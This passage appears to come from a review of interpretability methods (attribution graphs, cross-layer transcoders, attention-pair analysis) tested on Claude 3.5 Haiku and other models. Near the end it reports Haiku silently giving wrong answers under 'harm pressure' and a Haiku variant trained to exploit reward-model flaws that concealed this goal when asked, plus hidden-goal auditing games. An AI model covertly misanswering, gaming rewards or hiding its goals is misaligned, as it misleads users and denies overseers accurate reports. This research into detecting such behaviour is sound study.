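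Haiku correctly answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. On that prompt, the "can't answer" features are off or only weakly active. Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features.

A model can make up an answer when its "known answer" features are active for a question it can't answer correctly. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active on Karpathy's name, though more weakly. Haiku apparently recognised the name, which was enough to suppress the apology, and then guessed a famous paper from his field.

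Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in the original model:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not refuse |
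| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known" features | Eventually refuses |

The Karpathy result is the most useful because it concerns an error that Haiku made without any steering. Removing the supposed cause restored the refusal, as the account predicts. The third result does not fit the account well. If unfamiliar names promote the "can't answer" features, activating the "unknown name" features on Jordan's name might be expected to produce a refusal. The "known answer" features may simply have outweighed them. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

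Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and had shown that changing them affects whether a model treats a question as answerable. The graphs added an account of how these features interact, in which the model refuses by default and recognising a name stops the refusal.

### Why a graph of active features misses the circuit

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3 units of input from the features for conversations and −5 from the "known answer" features. Its total input is −2, so it stays off. Every edge leaving it is zero, so the feature does not appear in the graph for "Basketball". The "known answer" features are active, but if they act only by suppressing the "can't answer" feature, they have no path to the output either, and pruning removes them. The remaining path from Jordan to basketball is correct, but it doesn't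 explain why Haiku answered at all.

Researchers can still calculate the edges into a feature that is off, but they have to choose the feature first, and Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues took the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt and traced their inputs on the Jordan prompt, which revealed the inhibition. In this kind of comparison, a researcher writes two prompts that differ in one respect and examines every feature active on at least one of them. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be important for much future work.

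Comparing two lists of active features would have been enough to show that the "can't answer" features differ between the prompts, but the graph was needed to show which other features caused the difference. However, the researcher has to guess a useful contrast in advance, which loses one of the main advantages of attribution graphs, their ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching automatically for features that would become active if a single other feature were switched off. Such a search would miss a feature that two others suppress independently, because it would stay inactive if only one of them were switched off.

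A contrasting prompt also helped explain why Haiku was slow to refuse the puzzle whose initials spelled "BOMB". The graphs of its answer could not show why no strong path led to a refusal. When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, features for "make" and "bomb" together activate "making a bomb" features, which lead to features for harmful requests and then to a refusal. In the puzzle, the "making a bomb" features were not yet active when Haiku wrote "BOMB".

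Lindsey and colleagues found that activating one of them at that word, at ten times its later activation, could make Haiku refuse immediately. Steering with general features for the word "bomb" never raised the probability of refusal above 6 per cent. So Haiku had probably recognised the word but not combined the two ideas.

The intervention produced a refusal only when the attention patterns could change. Attention mattered even more for the features that mark the start of a new sentence, the point where Haiku eventually stopped complying. Switching these features off made Haiku refuse directly when attention was frozen, but continue to comply when attention could change. Freezing attention can therefore reverse the result of an experiment.

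### Copying "Sally" and choosing "B"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from features on the first "Sally" straight to the output. This edge shows where the name came from, but not why the model copied that word instead of another.

Earlier research on small transformers had already explained this kind of copying. Attention heads called induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here the current token is "Aunt", which was followed by "Sally" earlier in the prompt, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graph of this prompt could be seen as a step backwards from those earlier methods.

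Multiple-choice questions are a harder case, because the model may pick its answer entirely through where it attends. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for its answer, "B", leads back to features on the B option but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues got a better clue by searching the active features, where they found three that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these "correct answer" features play an important role, but the researchers could only conjecture how the features directed attention to B.

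### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

To explain such choices, Kamath and colleagues divide each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. An attention head computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at each position it could read from. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and softmax turns the scores for all positions into attention weights that add up to 1.

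Both vectors come from the residual stream, so the score for query position q and key position k is

S(q, k) = x_q · W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues replace each vector with its description by a sparse autoencoder, which is a sum of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out gives

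S(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(q) aⱼ(k) (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + remaining terms

Here aᵢ(q) is the activation of feature i at the query position, aⱼ(k) is the activation of feature j at the key position, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions. The remaining terms involve the constants and errors. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, and is positive if the pair increases the head's attention to position k and negative if the pair decreases it.

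For example, suppose a feature for "a multiple-choice answer is needed" has an activation of 2 at the final position, and a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 on option B. If the head connects them with a strength of 0.5, this pair adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to B's score. If the constant on the query side also pairs with the "correct answer" feature and adds 1, B's score is 4. If A and C have scores of 0 and the head can attend only to these three positions, B receives 96 per cent of the attention. Without the "answer is needed" feature, B's score would be 1 and its share 58 per cent.

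Because of the softmax, each position's share of attention also depends on the other positions' scores. If A's score rose to 4, B's share would fall to just under 50 per cent, though nothing about B had changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs for every position, including negative pairs, but they have to search by hand for those that kept the head from attending elsewhere. The number of pairs is another difficulty, since with 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions.

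### Finding the heads behind an edge

Researchers need to know which heads carried a particular edge before they can explain those heads' attention. In a graph built from transcoders, an edge can pass through heads in several layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. If a model had ten heads per layer and an edge crossed six layers, there would be eleven choices at each layer (one of the heads, or none) and about 1.8 million possible routes.

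Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through at most one head in a row. The contribution of head h to the edge from source feature s to target feature t, which they call its head loading, is

aₛ aₜ (dₜ · Cₕ dₛ) αₕ

where aₛ and aₜ are the two features' activations, dₛ and dₜ are their directions, Cₕ is the head's copying matrix and αₕ is the attention weight between the two positions.

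This design loses an advantage of transcoders, because effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer exactly linear. Kamath and colleagues tried two designs that instead add features for attention layers, but reconstruction errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the pairs of features explained

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" respond to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by connecting "first name" features on "Sally" to features for a title such as "Aunt" just before it. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of the copying heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

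The researchers had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's attention heads to get this result, possibly because later heads begin attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze attention in the heads they were not steering, they needed to change fewer than half as many. A single head's attention can also have several causes. When the aunt was called Mary Sue, one pair of features linked "Mary" to the token after an earlier "Mary", while another independently linked names of aunts and uncles to each other.

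The method also showed how "small" became "large", a step missing from the graph for opposites. On the French version of the prompt, a limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large". Suppressing the features for opposites on the query side of these heads made Haiku predict synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

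The heads that select B in the question about the war tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when the model has to give a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering the "correct answer" features down on option B and up on A or C, which changed Haiku's answer. This is good evidence for how the model turns a judgement about the options into a letter, though it is less clear how it reaches that judgement. The features for 1945 and the end of the war seem to contribute, but error nodes hide the details.

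Haiku answers "Yes" when a user asks whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two sets of attention heads connect the colour to the banana. "Concordance heads" attend to the banana when the colour fits and promote a feature for plausible properties, while "discordance heads" attend to it when the colour does not fit and promote a feature for contradictory statements.

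The features on "banana" that feed these two paths are mostly similar. An ordinary graph would therefore show much the same sources leading to opposite answers, and the difference makes sense only when the edges include the heads. To test this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The heads switched roles, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

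The same heads help Haiku check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Features for numbers that are 5 apart interact with the digit 5 in the question, and there was again no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. When Haiku produces a sum itself, it instead uses lookup features for pairs of digits. Checking an answer and finding one may therefore use different circuits, although two examples can't establish this in general.

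### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Haiku's answers to multiple-choice questions also change when the user states a harmful purpose. The model sometimes picks the wrong option instead of refusing, so the user has no sign that it has withheld anything. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied this behaviour, which they call harm pressure, in preliminary work from November 2025.

The test used 129 questions with two options each and paired every question with a statement of harmful intent. Haiku answered all of them correctly without the statement and 48.1 per cent correctly with it, close to the roughly 50 per cent expected from random guessing. A model that consistently chose the wrong option to mislead the user would score close to zero, so the overall result looks more like the statement disrupted Haiku's choices than like Haiku reliably deceived the user.

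One explanation is that the harmful statement changes which answer the model treats as true. If so, the "correct answer" feature should be more active on the wrong option. The feature was weaker overall under harm pressure, but in 93 per cent of cases it was still more active on the correct option. This rules out the explanation for most of the questions, if the feature is a good measure of what the model treats as true.

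Under harm pressure, the attention heads often attended more to the wrong option than to the correct one, so the answer must change before or during their selection. If a later layer were reversing a correct selection, the heads should still attend to the correct option as usual.

Goel and colleagues found the likely cause among the query-side features. The feature, which they call "refuse and redirect", is active in ordinary text when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing it raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 per cent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect, which is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention.

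The "refuse and redirect" feature interacts with features that detect harmful phrases, and this interaction lowers the attention score. It hardly interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so the pairs of features did not support the most obvious mechanism, which would be to reduce attention to anything with that feature. The strength of the interaction with harmful-phrase features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. In a normal distribution, about one random pair in 3,000 would be that far below average. A model has a vast number of pairs, so this figure would be weak evidence without the steering results.

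This mechanism explains a wrong answer only if the harm features affect the right option more than the wrong one. Two further experiments tested that condition. Amplifying a harm feature on the wrong option, to make it seem more harmful, raised accuracy to 81 per cent. But suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not consistently help. Goel and colleagues suggest that many features across several layers may contribute to detecting harm, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. Errors in the decomposition also interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers could not explain.

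Feature inspection and steering alone could have found the "refuse and redirect" feature and restored most of the correct answers. The analysis of attention suggests that the model knows the correct answer but gives another because of competition inside the heads that normally select an answer. From the feature's label alone, it would be plausible that the model instead decides to give a different answer.

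The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Later training must therefore have created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions. There are signs that the mechanism affects other behaviour too. On the same heads, "refuse and redirect" also interacts negatively with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, whom the model usually sends to a doctor. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a legitimate template.

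### Attempts to replace attention layers

Kamath and colleagues explain the attention of a model's existing heads, but heads may be the wrong units to study, as neurons often are. A single pattern of attention may be spread across many heads, and each head may take part in several patterns. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, found evidence of this in an 18-layer model. They trained multi-token transcoders, whose features can move information between tokens using any combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

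These transcoders reuse the original model's attention patterns, so they do not explain how the patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a replacement layer with many simple heads that would compute its own patterns. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the results were messy, and the team could not solve the problems with training it.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced a similar replacement called Lorsa. It has thousands of heads, each of which writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. Some are cleaner and more specific versions of known types, including induction heads. Many of Lorsa's parameters remained unused after training, but *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) greatly reduced the number of unused parameters by starting training from the directions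 the original heads use.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with transcoders, so that both the attention layers and the MLPs have interpretable replacements. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users could trace circuits this way in a Qwen-3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Attention appears in the resulting graphs as a separate type of node. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting one of these nodes lists the query and key features, alone and in pairs, that contributed most to its attention. This lets users analyze an open model much as Kamath and colleagues analyzed Haiku, though the model is much smaller than the latest commercial systems.

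Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave existing models further training that removes as many connections between tokens as possible while keeping the prediction loss near its original value. OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The smaller GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

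For some tasks, the circuits in the retrained models needed as few as a quarter of the heads and a hundredth of the connections. Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs with CLTs and found it much easier to identify the heads behind each edge. But the retrained model may use a different method from the original, so its graphs are most useful to a developer willing to deploy the retrained version, and less useful to someone who needs to explain a model already in use.

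Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, leave the model unchanged and divide its weights instead of its activations. Their method splits every weight matrix into many simple parts and trains the split so that only a few parts are necessary on any input. To make sure the rest are unnecessary, an adversarial procedure searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal does the most damage. The method works for both attention layers and MLPs, and some of the attention parts span several heads.

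Braun and colleagues built attribution graphs from these parts and used what they learned to edit how the model predicts emoticons. The edit is a useful test because it requires knowing which weights produce a behaviour. So far, they have applied the method only to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

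## How closely the graphs match the models they describe

Most of the graphs described so far are successes that researchers chose to publish. Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging how useful the graphs were, not measuring their accuracy, and the fraction depends on which prompts they picked. Ameisen and colleagues say that even the published circuits only partly describe what the model computed.

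A graph fails visibly when its paths lead back to error nodes that nobody can interpret. It can also clearly describe a mechanism that the model does not use, which a researcher cannot detect from the graph alone.

### What the features leave out

Transcoders copy a model's MLPs imperfectly. The normalised reconstruction error, which would be zero for a perfect copy, was about 11.5 per cent for the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for the largest CLT of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the case studies concern Haiku, so they rely on the less accurate CLT.

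The replacement model of the 18-layer model, without the added errors, matched the original's most likely token only about 50 per cent of the time. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on short passages of ordinary text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded trivial predictions. The test is severe because a mistake in any layer can spoil the prediction, and the figure would probably have been higher for easier tokens. Graphs come from the local replacement model, which includes the errors, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all graphs are wrong.

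Error nodes in a graph represent whatever the features miss. They were tolerable in most of the case studies but a serious problem on one prompt. A user asked Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, with the letters scrambled and the capitals mixed, and Haiku refused. The graph contains features related to refusal just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers can't trace what triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised, because the prompt is unlike typical text and the CLT probably reproduces the model badly on it. This limit matters for safety research, where unusual prompts like this one are often the ones that need explaining.

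### Predicted and measured effects

Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether graphs predict the effects of changing a feature in the original model. They switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much each later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Few pairs of features had a strong predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

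The figure somewhat overstates how closely the graphs match the models. Influence scores don't distinguish positive effects from negative ones, so the test doesn't either. Some of the agreement also comes from the test's design, because interventions with frozen attention are almost certain to confirm direct edges.

A related test measured how much the output probabilities changed when each feature was turned off. A feature's influence in the graph predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output, and its activation predicted it worst. The Sacramento example suggested that the most active features are often not the ones that matter, and this result supports that on a larger sample.

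The most demanding test compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. The researchers made the same small change in both models at one token position, for example by altering an early feature, and compared its effects on later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, or between 0.6 and 0.8 in the more detailed results for the largest CLT. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

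One layer on, the normalised squared error was about 0.4. An angle of 37 degrees alone produces an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the local replacement model gets the size of the effect roughly right at that point. In later layers, the effects in the two models gradually diverge in direction and can differ enormously in size.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation explains the sizes. If a change doubles the length of a vector in the residual stream, the original model divides the vector by twice as much, which cancels the increase. The local replacement model still divides by the old number, so the next layer receives a vector twice as long as it should be, and the discrepancy can grow with each layer.

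Larger cross-layer transcoders reconstruct the model's activations more accurately, but they were slightly worse at matching the direction of a change's effects and much worse at matching their size. Better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a transcoder responds to changes as the model does.

These results seem to conflict with the many successful interventions in the case studies. Those interventions succeeded partly because they tested coarse predictions. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features, checked only whether the activity of other groups rose or fell, and chose the layers that gave the largest effect. The same experiments also gave results that the graphs did not predict, such as the answer 91 without the "ends in 9" features and the stronger intervention needed to replace Texas with places outside the United States.

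A graph is therefore more reliable for identifying important groups of features and links between nearby layers than for measuring exact strengths or tracing long chains. Ameisen and colleagues similarly say their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

CLTs produce shorter and more complete graphs than per-layer transcoders. In a comparison on 260 passages of ordinary text, switching to a CLT raised the replacement and completeness scores more than any other change of method. But making the graphs easier to read may also make them less accurate. For example, the CLT graph for Copenhagen left out the reinforcement between city and country features.

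Kat Dearstyne, Kamal Maher and colleagues built a small example in which the right answer is known. They describe it in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*. Their model takes four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and has to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. They set its weights by hand. The first layer computes

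e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1, and if a and b are equal, both e and f are 0. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum of e through h is 2 only if both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The model always needs both steps, and it fails without the neuron that computes i.

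With enough pressure towards sparsity, a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Four first-layer features each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and each wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Four others handled the cases in which a pair matches. A graph made from this CLT would show a lookup table, although the model performs a two-step calculation. The graph would still have perfect replacement and completeness scores, because it would have no reconstruction errors.

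The CLT's training encourages this shortcut, which a per-layer transcoder cannot take because it has to compute the second layer's output from the second layer's input. The sparsity penalty on a feature depends on the combined length of everything it writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features that each write one such vector have lengths that add up to 2. The penalty also levels off once a feature is clearly active, so writing to another layer adds very little to the total penalty, while activating another feature adds much more.

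Real models have no known circuit to compare with, so Dearstyne, Maher and colleagues looked for indirect signs of the same behaviour. They trained a CLT for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, and its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 made with a CLT, the first two layers contributed nearly all of the output, while in graphs made with per-layer transcoders the contribution was spread evenly over the layers.

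Skipped steps would look like this, but so should the output of a CLT that works as intended. If it merges seven Copenhagen features into one at layer 1, the contribution moves to an early layer without losing any real step. The researchers propose distinguishing the two cases by the direction in which layers write. Layers that only repeat a feature keep writing in the same direction, while an intermediate result has its own direction.

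The researchers also report features in Gemma that respond to varied prompts and change the output when steered, but have no counterpart in the CLT. One reader replied that this CLT might simply have missed those features. Another argued that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on numbers other than 1 and −1. The researchers answered that two different procedures, such as two ways of multiplying, can agree on every input, and that an explanation should still identify the one the model uses. The second reader's standard may be enough for predicting a model's behaviour, but not for finding out whether the model reasoned or memorised.

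The bias towards leaving steps out gives little reason to doubt the Texas features in the Dallas graph. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is more doubtful, because a CLT could create or exaggerate such a shortcut by skipping intermediate steps.

Per-layer transcoders are not clearly more faithful than CLTs overall. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, their effects pointed in the right direction about as often as CLTs' did. Their errors in size were smaller one layer after a change but grew slightly faster after several layers. While training CLTs for Qwen-3, a reader of the LessWrong post tried one proposed remedy, which was to penalise what a feature writes to each layer separately. It made little difference to how the active features were distributed over the layers.

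### A transcoder that memorises what the model does not

A transcoder can misrepresent a model even within a single layer, as Olah (2025) demonstrates in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The underlying model in his example computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

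A transcoder trained on random lists learns these same two features. Olah then repeated one list throughout the training data, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When this list made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises the whole list and outputs it, although the model itself processes this list like any other. The sparsity penalty favours memorising the list because the transcoder then needs only one active feature for it instead of three.

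The transcoder and the model give the same output on the repeated list and differ only when the list changes. Suppose the memorised feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result, if it is positive, to all three places. For the list 1, 1, 1 it writes 1, 1, 1, which matches the model. If the first number falls to 0.9, the model outputs 0.9, 1, 1. The transcoder outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 if no other feature is active, as though each number depended on the other two. A graph built from this transcoder would contain the same false connections.

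Feature inspection with a sparse autoencoder avoids this risk because the autoencoder only describes the activations at one place and does not model the computation. Its features may still be unhelpful for understanding that computation. Olah writes that he had underappreciated how large a change it was to start modelling the computation as well. He expects the damage to be limited because a transcoder has to match the model after every layer, so it has little opportunity to use a different procedure. The example with four inputs suggests that a CLT has more opportunity, since it can work out later results directly from early inputs.

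Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes as the model does. This means matching the transcoder's Jacobian to the MLP's. Comparing the full matrices would take too much computation, so the method compares their effect on random vectors v and adds the average of

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

to the training objective. This removed the memorised feature, though the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. A perfect match may not even be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that are not part of any mechanism. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and the note covers only toy models.

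### A replication on a known circuit

Before CLTs existed, researchers had worked out part of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The second year has to be later than the first, and certain MLP neurons promote the later years and suppress the earlier ones. Because part of the mechanism was known, the task is a good check on circuit tracing. The interpretability company Goodfire ran this check in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

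Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features for GPT-2 Small. On average, 79 features were active on each token, and the replacement model had a token accuracy of 59 per cent, which Goodfire considers consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues. Goodfire built one graph, for the prompt about a war that began in 1711, and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. It then ran the prompt with about 100 other starting years and calculated which answers each feature promoted.

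The graph led to relevant features. Several were active just before the larger numbers in a series, including dates, prices and, in one case, a year in Roman numerals. Goodfire had not expected some of the others, such as features for whether a number is odd or even.

But the features did not behave like the known neurons. The feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18" promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year, so it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. The text that activates it suggests that it compares two numbers, but its effect on the output looks more like a general preference for large ones. Goodfire could not explain the difference, but noted that the calculation was done for each feature in isolation.

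Another feature is active only for starting years between 6 and 14, and promotes answers between 10 and about 30. Several such features could together make the comparison, each active for different starting years. In that case, the CLT would have found the right behaviour but divided it up differently from the model's neurons. The CLT may instead have learned a different method from the model's. One graph of one prompt is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and Goodfire picked the clearest features by hand. The replication is good evidence that circuit tracing finds features relevant to a task, but weaker evidence that it recovers the model's mechanism.

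### Automating the labels

Even an accurate graph needs labels. Anthropic estimated in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label and group features in their 100 graphs about capitals. They also compared its groups with groups made by people on 15 published graphs of Gemma 2.

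In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the feature that belonged to the group from ten candidates. It succeeded for 67 per cent of the human groups and 81 per cent of GPT-5 mini's groups of similar size, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In the other test, it had to pick the five passages that activated the group from ten, and it scored about 82 per cent for both kinds of group. The first test favours GPT-5 mini's groups, since GPT-5 mini formed them from the same written descriptions that the language model read. Human researchers may also have grouped features by their role in the graph, which these descriptions do not mention.

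Addition exposed a more serious weakness. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for about 200 addition problems and had a language model sort the names of the resulting groups:

| What the group's name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the problem, such as a digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

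Almost none of the names indicate that the model uses separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. Gemma may lack some of this structure, because the detailed account of these paths comes from a different model, Haiku. But on a sample of 20 such graphs, the groups scored 87 per cent on the test with ten features. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

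GPT-5 mini described each feature using five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It grouped the features without using their layers, their token positions or the edges between them. This is feature inspection applied to the nodes of a graph, so it can lead to the same error the researchers made when they mistook a lookup feature for a sum feature. A better annotator would also have to use the edges.

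Labels that take little effort to produce still make it possible to search many graphs for the few worth studying. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and examined ten themselves, of which two stood out. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma's next word was "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". In the other, groups for several kinds of Academy Award were active at once before the model named the category of a film's award.

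### Transcoder features or plain neurons

Some of these problems would disappear if researchers built graphs from the model's own neurons. Neurons are parts of the model, so nobody has to train a transcoder that may memorise its data or skip a step. A graph that includes all of them also needs no error nodes for the MLPs. The usual objection is that neurons are polysemantic and that too many are active at once.

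Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, and neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder. But they set every neuron below a chosen activation to zero to keep the number of active neurons low. This removed the neurons' main advantage, which is that together they reproduce the MLP's output exactly.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend neurons as a unit for circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Many neurons can be active on a prompt while only a few matter for the answer, so a neuron graph may still be small after pruning. The small sets of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic also support using neurons, as do the neuron-like transcoder features that Shabalin and Piotrowski found.

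Patel and colleagues compared the two kinds of graph on their 100 questions about capitals. They collected activating text for Gemma's neurons in the same way as for its transcoder features, and used GPT-5 mini to write descriptions of both from that text. Neurons in this model can have negative as well as positive activations, and the two may occur on different kinds of text, so each neuron received two descriptions. The researchers used the one that matched the sign of the neuron's activation on the prompt.

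| Average per graph | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes after pruning | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Nodes placed in a labelled group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share of nodes placed in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

The researchers kept more neurons than features so that a similar number would end up in groups. Nearly four in five neurons still had no clear place in the explanation. For the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont, but the neuron graph did not. For Wilmington, in Delaware, the neuron graph also lacked the groups for neighbouring Philadelphia and New Jersey.

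The comparison measures how well GPT-5 mini can explain each node from examples of text, not how accurately the graph describes the model. An unlabelled neuron may still be essential to the model's computation, and several neurons might represent Vermont together without any of them having a recognisable label. The method also groups nodes by description, which suits transcoder features better than neurons. Arora and colleagues have developed a different method for neurons that groups them by their patterns of attribution.

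The results suggest that transcoders make a graph easier to read but may describe the wrong mechanism. Neurons avoid that risk, but they leave much of the graph unlabelled. Patel and colleagues suggest using automated labels to compare neurons, per-layer transcoders and CLTs more systematically. Comparing them on the Dallas prompt, for instance, could help show whether the shortcut from Dallas to Austin exists in the model or only in the CLT.

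## When researchers use graphs and when simpler tools suffice

A graph takes hours to label and may still describe a mechanism that the model does not use. These drawbacks can be acceptable to a researcher who wants to understand the mechanism for its own sake. A developer auditing a model before release usually has a narrower aim, such as finding out why the model misbehaved in a test, and simpler tools have answered several questions of this kind.

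### Causes nobody had guessed

The main argument for graphs is that they do not require a hypothesis. To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a concept and collect examples of it. Using graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku even though they had expected improvisation.

Researchers also built graphs for a case closer to an audit, using a version of Haiku with extra training to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. This version avoided revealing its goal when asked. The graphs showed mechanisms through which it pursued the goal, and these were tied to the features for the assistant character that the model plays. A list of active features could have shown that the model represented the flaws, but not that this representation influenced a particular answer. Because the researchers already knew the goal,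 the case is much stronger evidence that a graph can explain how a hidden goal operates than that an auditor could use a graph to discover one.

Discovering a goal may not require a graph. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. It adds that the investigators also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. It is unclear whether they would have succeeded without those documents.

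### Google DeepMind's case for simpler tools

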